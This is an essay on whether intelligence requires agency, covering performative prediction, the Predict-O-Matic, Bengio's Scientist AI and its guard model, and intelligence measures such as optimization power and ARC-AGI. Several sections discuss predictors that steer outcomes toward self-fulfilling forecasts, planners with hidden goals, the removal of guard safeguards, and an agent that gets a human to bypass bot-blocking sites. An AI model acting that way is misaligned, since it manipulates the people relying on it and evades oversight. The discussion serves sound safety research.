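The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows how this agent would act for each goal can then work out every P to within

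$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 50% and an agent has δ = 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with up to 51 sub-goals, its behaviour reveals the probability to within about 11 percentage points. With up to 5,001 sub-goals, the margin shrinks to about one point.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most six times in ten pulls, or for it to open more than six times. A competent agent will usually pick the more likely goal. By varying the number six, a questioner can find where the agent switches goals, and so learn roughly how often the lever works. This doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the next step. Such an agent will pull the better of two levers whether that lever works 60% or 95% of the time,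 and Richens and colleagues prove that it needs no model of this kind.

Their proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the same conclusion holds for agents that see only part of it.

The theorem shows that competence requires knowledge. It doesn't imply that whoever has a good model is a competent agent, or that acting is the only way to get a good model. A Weather Watcher could have an excellent model of the weather and no way to pursue any goal. Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent that had learned from a record of random moves in a world with 20 states and five actions. Something had to make those moves, but it didn't need a goal or any skill. The researchers could recover an accurate model from the agent's behaviour, even though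 the agent failed completely at some goals.

A capable agent may also know less about causes than expected. Suppose a control room has two warning lights that always change at the same moment, and the operator can't set either one directly. She can be excellent at reaching her goals without knowing which light causes the other to change. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt found that an agent does need causal knowledge if it has to cope with a wide enough range of changes to the environment itself, such as an electrician disconnecting one of the lights.

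Richens and colleagues give one reason why an agent might have to learn by acting. In many real situations nobody can build a good enough model in advance, so the agent has to learn part of it as it goes, and only as fast as its surroundings respond. An ambassador can read everything about past negotiations and still have to make an offer to find out how this government will react, unless a colleague makes the offer first. But the ambassador has to act only because nobody has recorded that reaction yet, which doesn't show that any part of learning inherently requires an agent.

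### Does good prediction take steering?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that excellent prediction requires steering, partly because predicting the physical world sometimes takes new theories of physics, and discovering these takes experiments. Someone has to design the apparatus, start building it, and change the plan partway through if it turns out to need stronger magnets. They add that even choosing what to think about, and in what order, is a kind of steering.

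The argument for experiments is strongest when it is about how many tests a learner needs. Suppose a pipe has a leak at one of 1,000 places, and a test at any point tells whether the leak is before or after it. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining stretch will find the leak in ten tests. Ten tests at random points leave about 170 possible places on average. In harder problems, choosing tests well could determine whether a learner ever finds the answer.

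But an apprentice who watches the engineer, and who started out knowing as much as she did, finds the leak just as quickly without choosing anything. He is worse off only if he wants to know something else, such as where the pipe has rusted, because she chose the tests to answer her own question. Even though she holds the instrument, asking her to test a particular joint makes him an agent in the plainest sense, because it affects what he observes next. So a learner that only reads whatever experiments others happen to have done differs from one that can request new ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing about the value of being able to request them.

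Yudkowsky and Soares's point about thinking is different because nobody else can do the learner's thinking for it. Solomonoff's ideal predictor never has to choose what to think about because it considers every possible program, which a finite mind can't do. One could object that the choices might all be made in advance, since a simple neural network can run the same series of calculations for every forecast, fixed by its design and training. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that such a network will do worse on hard problems than a system that can notice it is getting nowhere and try another approach. That is very plausible, and I think it gives them a good case that an excellent predictor has to direct its own thinking, but not that it has to do anything to the world. The silent analyst directs her thinking whenever she drops one line of play and goes back to look at another.

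### Grounding without a body

A dictionary explains words only with more words. Many philosophers think that a system that only shuffles symbols has the same problem, and that its symbols mean nothing until something ties them to the things they stand for, a tie they call grounding. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that people have confused grounding with embodiment, which means being physically present in space, and that a mind could have all the grounding it needs without a body.

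Ma and Narayanan take four properties to be enough for intelligence: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that none of these requires a body, and that all except prediction require grounding. Language models can predict text extremely well, which Ma and Narayanan think requires only the statistics of a vast amount of writing.

Their example of a mind without a body is a language-model agent told to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each earns, and does more of whatever pays. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but only on the agent's instructions. It is hard to see what a body would add to this agent's intelligence. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency,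 Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, take the enactivist view that a system can't interact in real time or learn dynamically without a body engaged with its surroundings. Lampinen and colleagues' network seems to be a counterexample, because it has no body and still works out the causes in an unfamiliar world from its own experiments as it goes along.

On whether a mind can do without action, Ma and Narayanan side with the developmental claim. They say that understanding causes requires interaction, because a program that only manipulates symbols could not generalize beyond its training. Lampinen and colleagues' results count against this, since their network coped with an influence that was missing from every record it had learned from. Ma and Narayanan could reply that the network did interact, during the test. That explains how it found out about that one influence, but it had learned how to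 discover such influences before it ever took an action.

Grounding doesn't obviously require action either. A Weather Watcher's thought of dark clouds is tied to dark clouds because she has seen so many of them. Ma and Narayanan report that machines have learned about gravity from visual input alone, though they think a body would make this far more efficient. They also leave open whether a system could get grounding just from reading text, which would require no action.

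Action stays in their account mostly because of how they define the four properties. They count motivation as a part of intelligence, and they define learning from experience as changing oneself *in pursuit of a goal*. By this definition, a Weather Watcher whose forecasts improve from year to year hasn't learned from experience if she isn't trying to achieve anything by them. It would be more natural to say that she has, because she sees every day whether she was right and doesn't have to do anything to find out.

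## Can a predictor be used without acting on the world?

A Weather Watcher's forecasts stay in her head, but people build predictors in order to use them. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a predictor that doesn't act. A predictor that nobody consults changes nothing, but if people consult it, its output may influence what they do next and so affect the world.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

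Some forecasts, unlike a forecast of rain, change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call these forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

A forecast can also make itself wrong. Predicting heavy traffic, for example, may lead enough drivers to stay at home that the roads are clear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Sometimes people want a forecast to fail. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's illness early enough to prevent it. If the treatment works, the forecast turns out wrong, and a predictor scored only on accuracy is penalised even though its forecast helped prevent the illness.

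*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention. By that standard, publishing a forecast is more like acting on the world than observing it.

### The bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a computer's estimate of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If the estimate is 50% or more, depositors panic and a run follows with 90% probability. If it is lower, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the probability of a run is 10%. This simplifies an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues.

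A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because the depositors would stay calm and the real chance would be 10%. A forecast of 70% would be wrong too, because they would panic and the real chance would be 90%. But a forecast of 10% comes true, and so does a forecast of 90%. The logarithmic score rates these two equally, since either one has an expected score of

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.33$$

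A perfect forecaster told only to be accurate therefore has two equally accurate answers to choose from, one that keeps the bank safe and one that probably ruins it.

The tie depends on the assumed probabilities. If a panic led to a run 95% of the time, a forecast of 95% would also be accurate, and its expected score of about −0.20 would beat the calm forecast's −0.33. If instead the bank were so sound that a run had only a 2% chance when depositors were calm, the calm forecast would score better, at about −0.10. The better score goes to the forecast that leads to the more predictable future, whether or not that future is good for the depositors.

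In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if made. The 60% forecast scores lowest, at about −0.67, because it leaves the most doubt about the outcome. They prove that when several forecasts of a yes-or-no event would be accurate if made, the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest.

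Sometimes the forecast with the best score doesn't match the real chance of the event. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose its chance of landing heads is 65%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% is accurate, since 65 + 5 = 70. A forecast of 80% raises the real chance only to 72.5%, yet its average squared error is 0.205, compared with 0.210 for the accurate forecast. The 80% forecast scores better because it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

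Oesterheld and colleagues consider scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no effects, and show that none of them avoids this problem in every situation. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was typically wrong by about as much as if it had given one outcome 7 percentage points too many and another 7 too few. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as one likes if there is a limit to how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, but it must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, even a specially designed rule cannot make the error as small as one likes.

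### When would training favour one future?

So far the forecaster has maximised its score while taking its own influence into account. Whether a real system would do that depends on how engineers train it. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) raises this problem. People build the Predict-O-Matic to forecast as accurately as possible, and it interferes with the world in ways they never intended. For example, its prediction that stocks will rise makes them rise.

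John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He imagines a famous stock analyst who thinks a company will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that his column would make investors sell, which would correct the price. He drops the column and looks for a forecast that would stay true after people read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step. An ordinary predictor would treat itself like anything else in the world and wouldn't select forecasts for staying true once announced.

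In the discussion of Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that this depends on the training data. If engineers train the machine on a fixed record of the past, its forecasts can't change the outcomes they are checked against, so influencing the world gives it no advantage. But if the machine forecasts the future and the engineers adjust it according to what happens next, versions that make their forecasts come true will do better, and training will tend to select them. Finnveden added that the engineers might believe they were doing ordinary training when they were doing something closer to reinforcement learning. Maxwell agreed that training on later outcomes sounded more like reinforcement learning, and said it was not the design he had in mind.

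Even training on later outcomes doesn't have to select the future with the best score. Engineers can repeatedly fit the predictor to the latest outcomes, treating those outcomes as given. In the bank example, a starting forecast of 30% leads to runs 10% of the time, so the forecast moves to 10% and stays there. A starting forecast of 70% moves to 90% and stays there. In the smooth version, any starting point below 60% leads to 10%, and any above it leads to 90%, so depositors could still lose their money because of an arbitrary starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of training safer, because the resulting forecast is honest and nothing selects the future for a purpose. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the longer version of their paper, adds that an AI trained only on historical data might also never learn to consider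 its own effects.

Retraining may also never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, which makes the actual chance 10%, and crowd onto it otherwise, which makes the actual chance 90%. No forecast can be correct, so a predictor refitted to the latest outcomes will alternate between 10% and 90% forever. If the actual chance changed smoothly with the forecast instead of jumping at 50%, at least one forecast would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

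The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy described a subtler kind of drift in the same discussion. In each round, a machine predicts A or B, choosing each with the probability it assigns to that outcome. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. If it starts by predicting each half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so the machine starts to predict B slightly more often, which makes B more common still. It ends up always predicting B, and so brings about the more predictable of the two worlds, even though it assumes that its predictions have no effect.

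### Having effects and aiming at them

Kosoy's machine has a large effect without aiming at it, as does a thermometer when a low reading makes someone turn up the heating. One can test whether a predictor aims at its effects by looking at how it chooses among several forecasts that would each come true if made.

Engineers could test this with simulated depositors by starting with the original numbers, then raising the chance of a run after a panic from 90% to 95%. A predictor that aims for a high score would switch to the forecast that causes the panic. One that had settled on 10% through retraining would stay there, because its forecast would still match the observed outcomes. Only the first predictor would be steering the depositors, even though they read both forecasts.

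Agency in the minimal sense requires only having effects. A predictor that people consult meets this requirement because its outputs affect what happens next, and often what it observes later. A thermometer meets it too when someone reads it and adjusts the heating, which changes its later readings. Agency in the goal-directed sense requires aiming at an outcome, and a predictor can be very influential without doing that. A useful predictor therefore always affects the world, but it may not have to be goal-directed.

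That is worth having, but it doesn't make the predictor's influence harmless. In a comment on Maxwell's post, Demski imagines someone who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. At first it predicts his ordinary habits. Following the predictions makes him more regular, and the machine comes to favor the predictions he is most likely to follow, which makes him more regular still. Together they work as if they aimed to make his life predictable, though neither has that goal.

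### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a very capable system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

They say agency rests on three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees. A system's affordances are the actions open to it. It is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. Its intelligence is its knowledge and its ability to learn and reason. Only a system with all three is an agent in their sense. They note that a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and have no affordances, so they reject the conceptual claim that only agents can be intelligent.

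Goal-directedness, as they define it, involves an arbitrary choice between a goal and its opposite. A chess program makes such a choice because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs makes no such choice if its makers train it only to give accurate probabilities. If they count mistakes about dogs twice as heavily, it has a preference. The choice between the two accurate forecasts of the bank run is also arbitrary given the evidence, so a predictor could let a goal decide it without becoming less accurate.

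Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what causes what, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data, much as Solomonoff's predictor does. An inference machine would then use the theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The design removes goal-directedness and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues think removing either goal-directedness or the ability to act would be enough, but they restrict both in case one safeguard fails.

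One proposal for keeping a predictor from developing a goal is to train it towards a target that has exactly one correct probability for each question, so that it has no room to choose an answer for its effects. It would also carry nothing over from one question to the next, so it could not pursue a plan across them. Users could also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

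Asking about an imagined world where nobody sees the answer matters most for the bank. "How likely is a run if depositors read your answer?" has two correct answers, so the training target doesn't settle which one to give. "How likely is a run if nobody ever sees your answer?" has only one. Suppose the bank is shaky and this answer is 60%. The system reports 60% without favouring either outcome. If the newspaper prints that figure, however, depositors panic and the chance rises to 90%, so the figure is wrong about the actual world. The imagined world removes the system's opportunity to steer the outcome, but the forecast can still affect it.

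Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the system check whether releasing a forecast would influence the world in unacceptable ways, such as by swaying an election, and withholding the forecast if it would. This seems sensible, but people still have to decide what is unacceptable and how much risk to allow. Withholding a forecast can also have effects. If the newspaper prints a forecast for the bank every Monday but leaves it out one week, depositors may conclude that the bank is in trouble.

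A real neural network would also only approximate the single correct answer, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so something other than the evidence could still influence its output. They expect these errors to shrink with more computing power, so they think the system would become safer as it grows. They think the opposite is true of AI agents, because a more powerful agent can do more damage if its goals are wrong.

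Their paper is a research plan, not a report on a working system. They want to start by adapting an existing language model to estimate the risks of actions that AI agents propose, and in the longer term to train a new kind of system from scratch. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to carry out this research.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Suppose an airline wants to fill its planes and has a predictor that only answers questions. Somebody writes a short program that gets the predictor's estimate of how likely each of a thousand fares is to fill tomorrow's flight. The program sets the fare with the highest estimate, enters the resulting bookings into the predictor and repeats the process. The predictor still only answers questions, but together with the program it pursues a goal and responds to results. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and warn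 that a user could build such a loop without meaning to.

The program supplies a goal and a way to act, both of which Scientist AI is designed to lack. Like the cable connecting a Weather Watcher to a lamp, it adds almost nothing to the system's judgment. The objection gives reason to doubt that a system without agency will stay that way.

Not every predictor would work well in the loop. If airlines usually cut fares when a flight is selling badly, their records will associate low fares with empty seats. A predictor that had learned only this correlation would lead the program to raise fares. The program needs predictions of what would happen if someone *set* a fare, as with the two switches. Scientist AI is designed to make such predictions, because its theories describe causes and cover hypothetical cases. This ability would make it useful to scientists, but also unusually easy to turn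 into an agent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a copy of Scientist AI could serve as a guard that blocks an answer when the estimated probability of harm is too high. They say the guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. This could work where the developer controls access, but it won't stop someone who has a copy of the predictor and can remove the guard. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures aren't enough and also call for laws and international treaties.

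Another objection, from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that agents will outcompete tools. A person has to read a tool's answer and act on it, while an agent can act at once. The airline's loop could change fares every minute, and a rival whose manager approved each change would fall behind. Branwen also argues that agents will become more capable than tools because they can choose what to learn and what to compute, much as an engineer finds a leak faster by choosing where to test.

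The argument about speed is strong for fares but weaker where a person has to approve each decision anyway, as when a surgeon decides whether to operate. Bengio and colleagues largely agree that there is pressure to build systems with more agency, which they attribute to competition between companies and between countries. They think countries would find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system offered many of the same benefits, and they want Scientist AI to check the actions of any agents people do build. Whether this is enough depends more on politics than on the design. Branwen's argument, like Kokotajlo's reply to Barak, is about what people will build, not about what intelligence requires.

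### Dividing agency into parts

The airline's loop is a goal-directed agent, though none of its parts is one on its own. One proposal generalises this by dividing agency into goals, the means to act, knowledge of the situation and the ability to plan, any of which could come from a different system. People already divide agency this way. A driver chooses the destination and turns the wheel, while a navigation app works out the route. The executor of a will uses his own judgment and means to carry out a dead person's wishes.

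Bengio and colleagues' pillar of intelligence covers both knowledge and planning. Separating the two makes it clearer that planning, like knowledge, doesn't require a goal of one's own. A navigation app can plan a route to any address without preferring one address to another. It does more than a system that only forecasts, because it also finds a good course of action. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of agency the app supplies, and who or what supplies the rest, than to ask whether the app is an agent.

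The parts may be harder to separate in practice. A good plan often begins with finding something out, and what is worth finding out depends on the goal. Passing everything relevant from one system to another takes time, and parts that developers train together may work better than parts they train separately and combine later.

A planner might also have a goal of its own, either by accident or because its developer wanted it to, like a financial adviser who earns a commission on certain funds. The planner's advice could still be good, so checking whether its plans succeed might not reveal the goal. As with the bank run, cases where several answers are equally good would reveal more. If a navigation app keeps choosing, from several equally fast routes, the one that passes a particular chain of petrol stations, it is serving another goal as well as the driver's.

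## Should intelligence be measured by what it achieves?

A navigation app can find good routes and still favour one chain of petrol stations, so its results don't fully reveal its goals. They don't fully reveal its intelligence either. A driver may arrive early because she picked the route well, because every traffic light happened to be green, or because she has a faster car. Anyone who measures intelligence by what it achieves has to separate skill from luck and resources.

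### Luck and circumstance

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's proposed test for AI systems. The system starts with $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. A program that knew nothing about business could pass one time in ten by staking everything on a single fair bet at nine to one. Of a hundred such programs, about ten would pass, and their final balances would look just like those of programs that had traded well.

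Repeating the test reduces the role of luck, since a program that gambles would pass three times in a row only once in a thousand attempts. Good judgment can also lead to a bad result in a single trial. In Legg and Hutter's game with twenty $10 notes, the questioner shoots a player who sensibly says yes in the thirteenth round.

Whether it is sensible to say yes depends on how common armed questioners are. A player who always says yes collects $200 from a harmless questioner and $120 from an armed one before the shot. A player who says no in the thirteenth round, and yes in all the others, collects $190 from either. Counting only the money, always saying yes does better on average as long as fewer than one questioner in eight is armed. A player who values her life highly would want the proportion to be much smaller before she always said yes. Averaging over many games therefore reduces the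 effect of luck, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of game counts.

An agent can also succeed because success is easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hardly any agent could predict what it would see next, yet every agent would succeed, even one that did nothing. An environment is complex if describing it takes a long program, but it is difficult only if even the simplest good policy is complex. Legg and Hutter's environment is therefore extremely complex but not difficult at all.

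Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's score. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes a single score, such as 0.6, hard to interpret without knowing what a random agent would score. Leike and Hutter point out that the universal score includes environments that never give any reward and others that always give the maximum, so no agent can score exactly 1 or exactly 0. They mention a proposal to choose the weights symmetrically, so that a random agent scores exactly one half.

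Circumstances can also favour a whole species. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring measured intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, accepts something close to this, saying that biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive, so every living thing is intelligent. That definition alone does not easily explain why a crow seems more intelligent than a mussel, since both species have survived.

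### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky compares an agent's result with what would probably have happened without any agent. His measure ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then finds what fraction are at least as good as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the more optimization power the agent has shown:

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

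An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

Suppose a boat can land at any of 1,024 places, and its captain wants the northernmost. If she reaches it, she gets 10 bits. But suppose a current would have carried the empty boat to one of the four northernmost places, each equally likely. The current alone would have landed the boat in the top 1/256 of places, which is worth 8 bits, so the captain added only 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) builds this correction into the formula by using the probability of doing at least as well by default. The boat had a one-in-four chance of drifting to the northernmost place, which again gives 2 bits.

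The formula can give odd results when the default outcome is certain. If the current would definitely have taken the boat to the second most northerly place, the default probability of doing better is zero, and the captain gets infinite credit for reaching the most northerly place instead.

A deeper problem is that someone has to decide what the default is, which one commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers basically the entire problem. In the commenter's example, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same person shows more optimization power by getting one in the desert. Measuring how much more requires knowing how likely a taco is to turn up there anyway.

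The default also determines whether an agent gets credit for leaving things alone. Suppose a current is certain to carry the boat to the northernmost place if nobody steers. One captain works this out and keeps her hands off the wheel, while another is asleep. Both get 0 bits if the default is what happens when nobody acts, but 10 bits if it is what happens when someone turns the wheel at random, making every landing place equally likely.

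Neither default distinguishes the alert captain from the sleeping one, because each is compared only with what happened on this trip. The captains would differ on a day when the current ran south. Legg and Hutter's equation can account for that, because it scores a whole policy, not a single outcome. If the default is doing nothing, an agent that never acts gets 0 bits on every trip, however much it knows about currents.

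Optimization power measures how rare a result is, not how much thinking it took. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares writing ten million bits in which no two neighbours match with writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first condition, so writing one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Vastly more strings would make a pleasant song, so writing one counts for less, although it seems much harder.

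Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that does it. It would be the harder task for a mind that could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed. He thinks that how impressed people are depends on facts about human minds as well as on optimization power. This is a fair reply, but people who ask how intelligent something is often want to know how hard the problem was for *it*, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

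Other commenters wondered whether the measure could distinguish intelligence from wealth and power. One imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about many things that Einstein can't. Another imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with sensors and electricity but no means of affecting anything outside. This commenter objected that the AI would have no optimization power by this measure, so people would have to disregard it as an intelligence.

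Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits an agent achieves in one domain. This rules out a machine that does only one thing well, but money is useful in nearly every domain, and the AI on the disk can't achieve anything in any of them.

One remedy is to put everyone in the same circumstances before comparing them. An examiner could give Einstein the password as well, or connect the disk to a robot arm. Schools similarly give every candidate the same exam and amount of time. The result shows what each could achieve under standard conditions. This is a claim about ability, and it can be true of a system that never meets those conditions outside the test.

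### Who chooses the weights?

Standard conditions still have to include some problems and leave others out. The choice matters because an intelligent agent won't do better than a stupid one on every possible problem. Leike and Hutter show that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even doing nothing forever. This means that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. If a second policy does better than the first in one environment, there is another environment that rewards the first and punishes the second at the point where they differ.

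The weights alone therefore determine whether one policy ranks above another. They come from the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure the length of each environment's description. In 2007 Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as only simple machines were used.

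Leike and Hutter later showed how large the effect can be without such a restriction. AIXI begins with a particular action, such as going left. They construct an environment in which going left first brings zero reward forever, and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. They then choose a language that gives this environment, for example, 99% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while a simple machine that always goes right scores at least 0.99.

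AIXI hasn't made a mistake in any ordinary sense, because nothing warned it about going left. Whoever built the test knew AIXI's first action in advance and designed the test to punish that action. Bruiger similarly says that someone could customise a test to defeat any given agent, and he concludes that no fixed test can measure general intelligence.

Leike and Hutter can also change the language in a way that makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. If the agent has two possible actions at each step, every program in the new language begins with one extra bit for each step of the agent's life. A 1 swaps the two actions at that step, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Since every string of extra bits has the same weight, the two actions lead to the same results on average. All agents then get the same score, so even one that does nothing clever ties for the highest.

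Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural. The obvious response is to rule out unnatural languages, and Hibbard (2008) showed that Legg and Hutter's measure needs some such restriction to be unbiased. But the restriction is hard to define exactly. One idea is to allow only languages that a short program can translate into an ordinary language and back.

This idea assumes that people have already agreed on an ordinary language, and it fails to exclude some of the worst cases. Leike and Hutter estimate the length of the translations between an ordinary language and one that makes AIXI stick to a chosen policy because it expects to lose all future reward otherwise. For this to work whenever AIXI expects more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward, ten extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs in the second language. The length of the translation in the other direction depends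 mainly on how complicated the chosen policy is, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be.

A commenter on *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* argues that no single set of weights is correct. Instead, an operator could first override the agent's controls and force it to try various actions, so that it learns which ones it wrongly expected to be harmful. After a long enough learning phase, agents that started with different weights should come to agree. This could help an agent with bad assumptions, but it wouldn't fix a test that uses bad weights. The operator would also need to know which actions are safe to force, since the agent is right to avoid some of them.

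The results show that a single number for intelligence always reflects a judgment about which problems matter, but not that all rankings are equally good. For example, a language that treats going left as the cause of all misfortune is a silly basis for a test, and people can reject it without a complete theory of which languages are natural.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that practical definitions of human-level AI depend on such judgments as well. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Another proposal requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, whereas the *Levels of AGI* framework from Google DeepMind leaves physical tasks out. A system that proves theorems but has no hands would rate very differently under the three definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard these choices as flaws, but they want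 people to make them openly and give more people a say.

### Tests without interaction

Some tests measure what a system can work out from fixed material. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed the C-Test, in which the test-taker fills in missing letters in sequences. Legg and Hutter give the sequence a, d, g, j as an example with a complexity of 9. The next letter is m, because each step skips two letters. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and another that skips every second letter (a, c, e, g).

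The test measures complexity by a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the measure computable. Each question also has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives, so changing the reference machine is less likely to change the right answer.

A different kind of test measures how well a program can compress text. A good compressor uses short codes for whatever is likely to come next. A character that it gave a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one that it gave 1/4 takes 2 bits. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people could manage about 1. This is like programs giving the correct character a probability of about 35% each time, and people giving it 50%. At these rates, 100 megabytes of plain text would shrink to about 19 megabytes for the programs and 12.5 for people.

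A compression test could reveal something about how well a system would act. Legg and Hutter point out that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict which replies were likely at each point, so it could produce likely replies and pass a Turing test. They doubted that a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general AI. Language models have since weakened that doubt, because developers first train them on almost the same task as compression and then get them to do much more. Legg and Hutter's other doubt still seems right, because a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world that would be of little use for compressing an encyclopedia.

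These tests bear on the claim that intelligence can be measured only through action and its results. To take the C-Test, the silent chess analyst would have to give her answers somehow, but they would not have to change anything in the puzzles or get her anything she wanted. A tester could decode her answers from her brain activity and mark them just as well.

Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test is that it doesn't let the system learn by interacting. A few psychological tests do let people learn this way, because the tester gives feedback after each attempt at a problem and the person adapts before trying the next one. These tests take a lot of the tester's time and increase the risk of bias, but Legg and Hutter thought that using a computer as the tester could avoid both problems.

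### What did the ARC-AGI-3 scores show?

The ARC Prize Foundation now runs both kinds of test. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the system into small games without instructions. It has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. According to the foundation, people can solve all of these games.

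In early 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best AI systems scored about 0.5%. The gap might seem to show that these systems were excellent at solving problems as observers but nearly useless as agents.

The gap is real, but the tests differed in more than interaction. Developers had known about ARC-AGI-2 for a year, while ARC-AGI-3 was new. The score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that wins after many wasted actions gets little credit. The system also has to work out what its goal is. Legg and Hutter mention the same difficulty in tests on animals, which have to learn the task from rewards. A rat may fail because it can't solve the problem or because it hasn't understood what the problem is.

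A better way to measure the importance of interaction would be to test different systems on the same games. One system would choose its own moves. Another would watch a recording of those moves and then have to finish the game. If the second system did equally well, the difficulty would be in drawing the right conclusions from what happened. If it did much worse, choosing what to try would matter in its own right. A third system could read the rules first, which would show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the goal.

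The gap soon narrowed, and by September 2026 the foundation had recorded 62.7% for one system on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had also started in single digits when it came out in 2025. So the low scores in March were not evidence of a permanent limit on systems that begin as text predictors. Developers also train these systems by reinforcement learning, and the scores don't measure how much each kind of training contributed, so the later scores don't show that predicting text is enough.

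A score can also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Suppose a model scores much higher when its harness also keeps notes for it during a game. Which score better represents the model's ability depends on how much of that ability the added part supplies, as with the cable that connects a Weather Watcher to a lamp. A harness that only preserves the model's own notes is like paper for a mathematician, and it would be odd to measure her ability without it. A harness that contained strategies for the games would be more like a colleague helping her.

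### Ability and trying

A test records what a system does, which may fall short of what it can do. For example, the player in the Two Coins Game who understands the bias but keeps guessing one head scores below her ability. A correct description of her separates what she can do from what she is trying to do.

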